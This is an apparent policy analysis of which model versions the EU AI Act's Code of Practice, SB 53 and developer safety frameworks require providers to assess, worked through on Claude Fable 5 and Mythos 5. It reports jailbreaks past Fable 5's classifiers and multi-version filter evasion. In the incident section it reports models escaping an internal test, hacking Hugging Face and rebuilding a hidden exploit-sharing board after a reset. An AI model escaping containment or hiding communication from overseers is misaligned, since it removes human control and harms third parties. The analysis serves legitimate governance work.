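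The three groups would greatly reduce the work in the earlier example with 72 combinations. For cyberattacks, the provider would pick the coding version with maximum effort and control of a computer, once with public safeguards and once with reduced ones. For manipulation, it might pick the chat version in the same two setups. It would add the default chat version, because most people use it, and a helpful-only version, which wasn't among the 72. The provider could then look for dangers that these few versions miss, instead of testing every combination.

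### What "most advanced" could mean

The Code doesn't define "most advanced". The phrase could mean the version with the best overall performance, the newest version, or the version most capable of causing a particular harm, and these can be different versions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 was far better at cyberattacks than the older Claude Opus 4.8. In a test based on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

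The order was reversed for manipulation. Anthropic had helpful-only versions of both models run simulated influence campaigns and measured the share of 70 success criteria each met. In a campaign to discourage people from voting, Opus 4.8 met 73.3% and Mythos 5 met 67.1%. In a campaign to inflame social divisions, the figures were 55.1% and 46.8%. Each figure comes from only nine simulations, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, if these had been two versions of one model, a provider choosing between them by overall ability would have picked the one that scored lower in both campaigns.

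Samwald and colleagues use a more precise phrase in Measure 3.5 of the Code, on monitoring after release. It requires providers to give independent evaluators free access to the "most capable model version(s) with regard to the systemic risk". Under that wording, a provider has to rank its versions separately for each risk, so evaluators testing for cyberattack risk might receive a different version from those testing for manipulation. The measure applies only to versions on the market, while the glossary has no such limit.

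Measure 3.5 also requires that evaluators get the corresponding version with the "fewest" safety mitigations, which can always be identified by comparing versions. The glossary instead uses the phrase "limited or no" safeguards, which requires a judgement. A provider whose versions all have strong safeguards could therefore argue that its second group is empty. The argument wouldn't help it much, since the Code separately requires testing that matches what relevant attackers could get out of the model.

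The better reading is that a provider should look for the most advanced version separately for each risk. A recital of the Code calls for an interpretation that serves the Code's purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and providers assess systemic risks one at a time. It would also be odd if evaluators received a version after release that the provider had never considered before release. A lawyer might still argue that the drafters chose different words because they meant different things, and that "most advanced" therefore refers to overall ability. The AI Act gives this argument some support because it uses "most advanced" in a general sense when it defines high-impact capabilities.

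The choice between these readings should rarely matter in practice. A version that is unusually good at one dangerous task adds to the risk, so the "in aggregate" wording covers it even if it isn't the most advanced overall. But the provider would have to notice that version first, whereas ranking versions by risk would identify it directly.

The dispute also can't be resolved by comparing different language versions, as the Court of Justice often does when a phrase in EU legislation is unclear. The Code's only official language is English, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page points out.

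### How many users make a version widely used

The Code gives no number for wide use either. The AI Act has a possible benchmark in Annex XIII, which presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But the Commission uses that number to help decide which models carry systemic risk. Applied to versions, it would probably include almost everything that a large developer sells through its API and would leave out a version offered only through a consumer app with 50 million users and no business customers.

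The Code's list of risk sources includes both business users and end-users, and specifically includes people who use a product with the model built in. A version with one customer can therefore be in wide use if that customer is a social network, and a provider that counted only accounts or contracts would miss this.

For a risk that depends on reach, a version's number of users is a better measure than its share of total use, which becomes misleading for large providers. If a model has 500 million users, a version with 2% of them has 10 million, more than the population of many EU countries.

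Before release, a provider can only forecast how much people will use a new version. The Code requires the Model Report to describe how the provider expects people to use the model, and according to a recital, providers should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks. A provider could estimate the new version's number of users from how quickly customers moved to the previous one.

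Business customers may take months to move to an updated version. If a provider releases one in March and most of these customers stay on the old snapshot until September, the old version remains in wide use throughout the summer. Under the lifecycle rule described earlier, the law usually treats both snapshots as the same model, so the provider has to keep counting the old one even though it's no longer the most advanced.

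### How risks add up across versions

"In aggregate" implies that the provider has to consider the versions' combined risk, but the Code doesn't explain how to combine them. Suppose a provider estimates the yearly chance that each of three versions will help cause a major cyberattack as 1%, 0.8% and 0.5%. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one version does so is

1 − (0.99 × 0.992 × 0.995) ≈ 2.3%.

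If the provider's limit is 2%, each version is within it, but the model as a whole exceeds it. A provider that assessed each version separately would miss this.

However, the chances may not be independent. If all three estimates concern the same few criminal groups, and each group would use the best version it could get, the combined chance may be little more than 1%, and adding up the estimates would exaggerate it. Removing one of the weaker versions would then barely reduce the risk, because the groups would already be using a stronger one.

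Versions can also be more dangerous together than either calculation suggests. An attacker might use a capable version with strict filters for the innocent-looking parts of an attack, such as understanding a large program, and a weaker version with fewer filters for the parts the first one blocks. Neither version could complete the attack alone. A provider would miss this if it tested each version separately and combined the scores, whatever formula it used.

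The calculation assumes that the provider has percentages. The Code also accepts qualitative estimates, such as "moderate" or "critical", and three "moderate" ratings can't be added together. A provider using these labels would have to describe who could use each version, whether they are the same people, and how the versions might work together. It could then judge the overall risk directly. This leaves a lot to the provider's discretion, but it's possible to check the reasoning.

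The Code requires a provider to decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is. The provider must therefore combine versions and types of risk in separate steps. For cyberattacks, it first combines the contributions of its versions, then considers the result alongside the risks from weapons, loss of control and manipulation. The Code has no formula for either step.

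A provider can still save work by assessing what a version does separately from how many people use it. Suppose version A is at least as capable as version B for a given risk and has no stronger safeguards. Testing A then gives an upper limit on B's danger per user, so B may not need testing. But the provider still has to include B's users in its estimate, because they add to the model's reach. The Code doesn't set out this method, but it fits both the "in aggregate" wording and the recital against duplicate assessments.

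### Applying the definition to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are a convenient test of the definition because they have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic released both in June 2026 and followed the same approach in September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The June system card doesn't sort the versions into the Code's groups, so their groups can only be inferred from what the card reports about them.

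Fable 5 is the public version. Besides Anthropic's usual safeguards, it has classifiers, which are programs that detect attempts to distil the model and requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the development of frontier AI. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted. At launch, it was available to vetted partners that defend important software, and Anthropic was setting up a separate programme for vetted biology users.

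Fable 5 comes in several forms. Claude's apps automatically send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, the older model, and notify the user. The API blocks flagged requests by default, but developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer them. The apps also use Anthropic's system prompt, while API users may have none. On a test of harmful requests, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 98.5% of the time with the claude.ai system prompt and 96.9% of the time through the API without a system prompt.

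Anthropic also used a helpful-only version and several snapshots from different points in training. The table shows a selection for cyberattacks and manipulation. "Covered" means that testing another version should be enough, though the provider would still count the covered version's users.

| Version | Group | Test for cyberattacks? | Test for manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in Claude's apps | Most advanced; widely used (inferred) | Covered by Fable 5 through the API | Yes |
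| Fable 5 through the API | Most advanced; probably widely used (inferred) | Yes, with Opus 4.8 as fallback | Yes, without a system prompt |
| Mythos 5 for software defenders | Most advanced, with limited safeguards | Yes | Covered by Fable 5 through the API (inferred) |
| Mythos 5 for biology users | Most advanced, with limited safeguards | Covered by Mythos 5 for software defenders | Covered by Fable 5 through the API (inferred) |
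| Helpful-only version | Few or no safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Early training snapshots | None | No | No |

The selection requires tests of four versions in total, three for each risk. A version can belong to more than one group. Mythos 5, for example, is both one of the most advanced versions and the less protected counterpart of Fable 5.

#### Cyberattacks

Mythos 5 belongs in the cyber assessment because it has the model's full ability and the fewest filters of any version available to customers. Anthropic ran all its reported cyber capability tests on Mythos 5 with safeguards off.

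It is useful to test the helpful-only version too, because Mythos 5 still has trained refusals. It refused 90.25% of the openly malicious coding tasks Anthropic gave it. The refusals evidently didn't prevent it from doing well on the Firefox test, where the task was to exploit known flaws in a test environment. But an attacker who had removed the refusals might get help with tasks that Mythos 5 refuses, and testing Mythos 5 alone could understate how much.

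The need to test Fable 5 for cyberattacks is less obvious. Anthropic concluded that it helps with them no more than Opus 4.8 does, because the classifiers send such requests to Opus 4.8. The evidence for this is good as long as the classifiers work. In one benchmark, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit Chrome's JavaScript engine. In another test, an automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its normal safeguards.

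The classifiers don't always work. Within a few hours, testers from the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably complete long attacks. The company Trajectory Labs found a way to make Opus 4.8 exploit a Firefox flaw even though the model had safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

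If that second method also worked on Fable 5, the attacker would reach a model about ten times as successful at such exploits. Anyone can try to break Fable 5. If 1,000 people tried to misuse it and 1% got past the safeguards, ten attackers would have the model's full ability. If the restricted programme had 5,000 users and one was malicious, it would add only one more. The public version could therefore account for most of the cyber risk, despite having the stronger safeguards.

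The API is the better place to test Fable 5 because attackers can automate their attempts there. The tester should turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8, since it would give an attacker some help even when the classifiers worked. Judging by the design, the API test should also cover the app version, which has a similar fallback but is harder to automate, unless the apps have a flaw of their own.

#### Manipulation

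The new classifiers don't target manipulation, so Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through the API should behave much alike on this risk. In its launch post, Anthropic also expects Fable 5's alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as intended, to be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model is the same. This reasoning is sound for behaviour that comes from the weights, but not for behaviour that depends on the system prompt.

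In one of Anthropic's early test cases, reviewers asked Mythos 5 for voter outreach scripts that would appear to come from local community members. It produced them, even though it had written in its reasoning that this could be deceptive. Adding the claude.ai system prompt reduced the problem. This is a single case from a test that Anthropic was still developing, but it's a good reason to test Fable 5 both in the apps and through the API without a system prompt.

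The assessment also needs the helpful-only version, because the fully trained version refused almost immediately to run the influence campaigns. Anthropic judged that the model would still need substantial human direction and rated the risk as low.

That test covers people who set out to run a campaign. It doesn't measure whether Fable 5 might itself influence the views of millions of ordinary users, which is where wide use matters most. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness is more relevant to that risk. It gave Fable 5, with the public system prompt, 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political positions, and the result was comparable to Opus 4.8's. But a model can treat both sides equally and still distort users' beliefs, and the Code is particularly concerned with manipulation over many turns of conversation. A full assessment of the app version would also need to test for that.

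#### Versions left out

The early snapshots provide evidence but don't need to be selected. The UK AI Security Institute tested early checkpoints for cyber capabilities, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, used a pre-release snapshot to study whether the model could automate AI research. Customers received the final version, which the provider can reasonably expect to be at least as capable, so the results from early checkpoints are better treated as a lower limit on what the final version can do. Anthropic's staff also used a nearly final version in their daily work, but whether a version used only inside the company counts is a separate question.

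It is also reasonable to leave Mythos 5 for biology users out of the cyber tests, because the test of the version for software defenders covers it. The biology version poses less cyber risk than the defenders' version if it keeps the cyber classifiers, and the same risk if it doesn't. The selection would be different for biological risk, where the biology version would be one of the first to include.

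Different effort levels don't need separate rows, because testers already have to find the settings at which each version performs best. They can't assume the highest setting is best. On Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business, Fable 5 did better at high effort than at maximum.

Opus 4.8 is harder to classify. It is presumably a separate model with its own assessment, but Fable 5's users sometimes receive its answers. In parts of its risk assessment, Anthropic treats Fable 5's behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. The Code allows a single Model Report for several models when the assessment of one makes no sense without the others, which seems to fit this case. External testers also used a variant of Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's as a stand-in for testing those safeguards. That variant isn't a version of the new model.

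Another problem is that the helpful-only version used for most of the biology tests came from an earlier snapshot than the final Mythos 5. The Code calls for a version that "corresponds" to the most advanced one but doesn't specify how closely. Anthropic didn't compare the two directly but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That may well be right, but a short comparison on harmless biology tasks, which neither version should refuse, would be better evidence.

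Any such selection also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and by 11 June had changed the safeguard against frontier AI development so that flagged requests went to an Opus model. The weights and the name stayed the same, but under the glossary, Fable 5 with the new safeguard was another version.

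## Unreleased and internally used versions

Developers have many versions they never offer to customers, such as checkpoints, helpful-only versions and models whose release they cancelled. Under the AI Act, whether a provider must assess one of these versions depends mostly on whether the version belongs to a model already on the EU market. The law is least clear about models that have never been on the market in any form. This uncertainty became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when unreleased models broke into other organisations' computers.

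### What the Act excludes

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, meaning before the provider first makes them available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before that point. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. A company with only unreleased models may therefore not be a provider. On this reading, the duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report incidents begin at release.

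Other provisions make sense only if some duties begin before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the duty to notify the Commission can also begin during development.

The Code's risk-management duties also cover a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the duties on serious incidents do too. But the Code is only a means of meeting the Act's duties, so it can't extend them to models the Act leaves out.

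These provisions are compatible if the provider eventually sells the model. The provider can experiment freely at first, but by release it must be able to show that it assessed the risks, including those that arose during development, so it has to start assessing them before then. If it never sells the model, it never has to show that it assessed the risks.

Providers also use unreleased models for purposes other than research. One of the Act's recitals exempts a model that its provider uses for purely internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An unreleased model that sorts a company's job applications would not qualify, because it affects the applicants' rights. A model that suggests experiments to researchers probably would. A model that writes much of the code in the company's products is harder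 to classify. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so the most capable models may not qualify for the exemption. However, a recital can only help to interpret an article, not override it.

The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing on the market and that it would judge incidents case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". His objection has merit, since a company needs to know its duties before its staff start using a model.

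### Internal versions of a model already on sale

Under the lifecycle rule, once a provider has placed one version of a model on the market, the research exclusion no longer fits the other versions, because the model they belong to is already on the market. A provider that claimed a separate research phase for each new version before its release would be treating its versions as separate models for the exclusion but as a single model for everything else.

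The assessment has to cover only the internal versions that add to the model's risk. A version that no customer can use can still add risk, because someone may steal its weights, an employee may misuse it, or it may get into other people's computers on its own. Internal versions are often newer and less restricted than public ones, so the most advanced version with the fewest safeguards may be one that only employees can use. The provider should consider testing that version first.

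The rule can treat equally dangerous models differently. Suppose company A sells a model and trains a much stronger version of it for its own engineers. Company B trains an equally strong model from scratch, also only for its own engineers. Company A must consider the in-house version when it assesses the model it sells, while company B may have no duty to assess its model.

A version's status can also change after the company shelves it. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept the base model for further training. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from that base and is on the EU market, the two are legally one model, and the research exclusion no longer covers GPT-6.1. Before GPT-6.2's release in November, the exclusion could cover GPT-6.1 only if OpenAI was not already selling something else built on the same base.

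A shelved version left unused on well-protected servers adds little risk, so OpenAI could cover it briefly in its assessment. If employees or automated agents still used it, OpenAI would need to explain what they used it for and what safeguards were in place.

### Versions offered only to selected partners

Under the AI Act, a company makes a model available when it supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so one business customer in the EU could be enough. Limiting access may reduce a model's risk, but it doesn't remove the duty to assess that risk.

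Anthropic gave only selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. If Anthropic supplied the model to any of them for use in the EU, it placed the model on the EU market. If they all used it only outside the EU, the EU AI Act may not have applied.

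It may be hard to tell where a multinational partner uses a model. A US company could run Mythos Preview on American servers to look for flaws in software that its European staff maintain. Server location seems a poor test, because the Act refers to supply for use on the EU market. But the company could argue that its security team in the US was the user.

Offering a public body access to a model for testing probably isn't a commercial supply and so wouldn't place the model on the market. If it did, companies would take on extra duties by cooperating with regulators. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without obtaining access, while the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to Agence Europe.

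### Whether the Act applied to the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the models were looking for the solutions to the benchmark. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

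#### The case that the Act did not apply

Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The model was unreleased and the test was internal, so Article 2(8) appears to exclude it. The duty to report serious incidents also applies to providers of models on the market. Technology lawyer Barry Scannell made a similar argument in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape during development as putting it into service.

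The Act's wording supports this view. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to someone in the course of business, and OpenAI didn't supply anything to Hugging Face. A company that faces fines of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover can also reasonably expect the law to be clear about what it covers. OpenAI could add that the break-in happened before August, when the Commission gained the power to impose those fines, although the duties already applied.

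#### The case that it did

A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission wouldn't enforce the AI Act during testing, but that "the AI Act becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official regarded the Hugging Face incident as such a case. Bot Mutiny reports that Euronews noted that the incident affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

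Article 2(8) partly supports this position because its exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the escaped models were acting on real systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment.

The virus comparison is a good argument for a law that covers escapes, but it doesn't show that the Act covers them. Whether a model has been placed on the market depends on whether someone supplied it, not on what the model did. The exception for real-world testing isn't a perfect fit either, because the Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose to gather data, and an accidental escape hardly meets that definition. A court might still apply the exception, since it would be odd to regulate a planned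 test on real systems more strictly than an unplanned attack on them.

The Commission would have a better argument if the research model came from the same pre-training run as a model that OpenAI already sold in the EU. News reports call the OpenAI models "unreleased", but this doesn't settle whether they were legally new models or new versions of an existing one. If they were versions of a model already on the market, the exclusion for research before release wouldn't apply. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to know which models were behind the incidents, so it may be able to check whether they were new models or versions.

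The same question is easier to answer for at least some of the Anthropic models. The company identified the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic has offered the first two to customers, so the Commission would need to find out whether the tests took place before or after those models reached the EU market.

The Commission could also focus on how the companies managed their research. People quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Küsters' account of the events before the break-in supports this approach. OpenAI discovered that copies of a model had turned an internal software tool into a shared message board for swapping exploits. The company reset the board and closed the flaws that had made it possible, but a model that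 was still running rebuilt the board within two days. The copies resumed sharing exploits and eventually got into Hugging Face.

If OpenAI had a duty to assess risks during development, the Commission could fairly ask why that model was still running. But the Commission would first have to show that the duty applied, which again depends on the model's link to one on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

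Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, Euronext reports. OpenAI also filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to exchange messages. These reports don't settle the matter, because a company can report an incident without accepting that it had to. The Next Web notes that nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI filed the wiki report under.

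Based on the public evidence, a model with its own pre-training run probably still falls under the exclusion if it escapes during a genuine test. Lagodinsky thinks the Act should be enough to regulate frontier models, but he told MLex it would need updating if the exclusion were that broad.

### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mondaq probably used the date of the announcement. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for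 technology, posted on LinkedIn about its enforcement of the Act on the weekend of 29 August.

Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that she confirmed OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

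The Commission's safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. This question matters most for internal versions, since developers run their riskiest tests before release. The answers could also help the Commission judge how a provider manages the models it sells, so asking the question doesn't commit the Commission to the view that the Act covers every unreleased model.

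The companies had replied by early November, and the Commission then sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen said it sent them on 6 November, although Bloomberg's sources say the Commission contacted both companies about the incidents in October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. Uuk reports that it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. According to ECO, Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

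Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. There was therefore still no formal decision on how far the research exclusion extends.

If the Commission finds a breach involving an unreleased model, it would do better to require safeguards or run its own tests than to try to remove a model that was never on sale. Scannell told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict models from the European market, but the European Commission lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among its powers. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes the detailed rules for testing, which took effect on 10 August and cover how providers must give access to a model. The Commission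 can use these powers only if the Act applies to the model.

### How California's SB 53 treats internal use

SB 53 avoids much of the EU's dispute because some of its duties expressly cover internal use. The law applies to a developer once it starts training a frontier model, even if it never sells the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents human oversight. They must also explain how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively internally.

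These developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. If company B in the earlier example were large enough, it would have these duties even though it never sold its model.

SB 53 is also clearer about access for selected partners. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless it does so mainly to have the model developed or evaluated. By that definition, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview if its partners mainly used the model to protect their own software. Giving it to an outside laboratory for safety tests wouldn't count as deployment.

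The internal-use duties are still fairly light. The developer decides how thorough its assessments are, and the state receives only a summary. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a developer could leave out many serious but smaller risks. According to Huxiu, the main disclosure duties in US state laws still depend on deployment, although an Illinois law also lists development as a trigger.

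SB 53 clearly covers the model, but it might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in either. Reportable incidents under the law include a loss of control that causes death or injury, but there are no reports that the break-in hurt anyone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That might apply to the secret message board, but Küsters writes that concealment wasn't the main problem. The EU's Code does cover cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days, but the EU's rules may not cover the model.

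## How developers' own safety frameworks choose versions to assess

Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting the most severe risks of their models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but SB 53 now requires large developers to have one, and the Code requires the same of its signatories. A company's choice of what triggers an assessment can therefore have legal consequences.

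Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all first used numerical triggers based on computation, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added time limits. All three have since replaced the numbers with judgements about capability.

### The older triggers: compute and the calendar

The numerical triggers used effective compute, which adjusts the amount of computation used in training for improvements in training methods:

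effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

If new methods reach the same performance with half the computation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Suppose the last model a company assessed took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The next one takes 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses methods twice as efficient, so its effective compute is 2.5 × 2 = 5 times the last model's.

Whether this model needed a new assessment depended on the company. It would have needed one under Anthropic's policy, which called for an assessment at every fourfold increase, and under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, which set the interval at a doubling. It would not have needed one under Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, which aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase.

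Fine-tuning uses little computation but can still improve a model, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind added time limits. The last column of the table shows how soon a developer would reach each compute trigger if its effective compute grew ninefold a year. That rate is illustrative, not measured, and comes from an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in which compute and efficiency each triple in a year.

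| Framework | Increase in effective compute | Time limit | Months to reach the compute trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | No fixed interval | 3.8 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 3 months | 7.6 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4× | 6 months of improvements after pre-training | 7.6 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 3 months of fine-tuning | 9.8 |

At that rate of growth, if a framework has both a time limit and a compute trigger, the time limit always comes first. If progress doubled in speed, which in Anthropic's illustration means 81-fold growth a year, a fourfold increase would take only 3.8 months.

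Anthropic's fourfold interval relied on a safety margin. The original policy called for tests that would give a warning while a dangerous capability was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away. If a model passed, a successor with four times the effective compute should still have been safe, and Anthropic would then test again. But Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. Without a known margin, Anthropic had no particular reason to test at four times the effective compute rather than at three or eight.

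Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, and some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. It concluded that the three-month cycle pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well, and in October 2024 it extended the limit to six months. The rewritten policy of February 2026 has neither the compute trigger nor the six-month limit on improvements after pre-training.

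OpenAI changed its approach because, according to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning let it build better models more often and with less training than before. This also made compute a poor trigger, because a model can gain a lot of capability before its effective compute doubles. Scaffolding improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than the new generation of model had, but it adds nothing to effective compute.

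### Anthropic's trigger

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has publicly deployed as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. Between these reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The risks in question are chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and "high-stakes misalignment", meaning that a model with access to sensitive systems might sabotage them.

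Anthropic gives no number for "significantly". Comparing a new version with a model that has been publicly analysed, rather than with the previous version, can catch small upgrades that add up. Suppose Anthropic regards a rise of ten points on some capability scale as significant and has analysed a model that scored 100. It then releases versions scoring 104, 108 and 112 without any public analysis. Each is four points better than the last, but the third is 12 points better than the analysed model and triggers an analysis. The comparison no longer catches this accumulation if Anthropic publishes a short analysis of each version, because an analysis in a system card counts and raises the baseline.

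The policy has no separate rules for fine-tuned versions, distilled models or new tools. If Anthropic sells a fine-tuned or distilled version as a separate model, that version should appear in the next Risk Report. A new tool would trigger an earlier analysis only if Anthropic decided that the tool made the model significantly more capable. The policy doesn't define "model", so Anthropic decides whether two configurations with the same weights, such as Fable and Mythos, count as one model or two.

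Anthropic's framework covers an internal model if the company finds that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those of models already analysed. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic has 30 days from that finding to publish an analysis. Employees may use the model during those 30 days, and may have used it for weeks before the finding, so the public analysis isn't a reliable check before internal use begins.

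Under Anthropic's framework, changes to safeguards don't trigger an immediate analysis. Anthropic promises either to follow the practices a Risk Report describes or to track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. It also says it should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. If it weakened a filter a week after a report, readers might not learn of it for almost six months.

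An assessment under the new policy also has weaker consequences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks acceptable. Since February 2026, an assessment has mainly led Anthropic to publish an argument about whether the benefits justify the risks. The firmer commitments to delay apply only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a significant lead. The company argues that if one developer paused, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace.

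Critics disagree about whether this is an improvement. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions, and he regards flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. GovAI thinks it is better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but that the result will depend on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how its competitors react. The change makes Anthropic's choice of versions harder to check, because outsiders could tell whether it had missed a six-month deadline but can hardly tell whether it was right to decide that a new model wasn't "significantly" more capable.

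### OpenAI's trigger

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a new or updated deployment if it has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and no existing report on safeguards addresses the risks. The thresholds are High, for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for capabilities that could open up new ones. Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether slower and more thorough tests are necessary. The committee also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

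OpenAI gives examples of what it covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents used only inside the company
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, publishing the weights or adding major features, if the change makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable
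- an incremental update or distilled model whose capability has increased unexpectedly and significantly

OpenAI's wording is more specific than Anthropic's, especially about changes that don't alter the weights. If OpenAI gave an existing model control of a computer, it would have to consider whether the old assessment still applied. The examples don't include weakening a filter, but the same wording covers it if the safeguards report had relied on that filter.

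The rule for incremental updates and distilled models is hard to apply in practice because OpenAI needs some test result to discover that a capability has increased unexpectedly. The framework requires the automated tests only for models it covers, but an update may be covered only because of what those tests would have found. Ordinary product benchmarks would show a general improvement but would be less likely to show that a small coding model had become unusually good at writing exploits.

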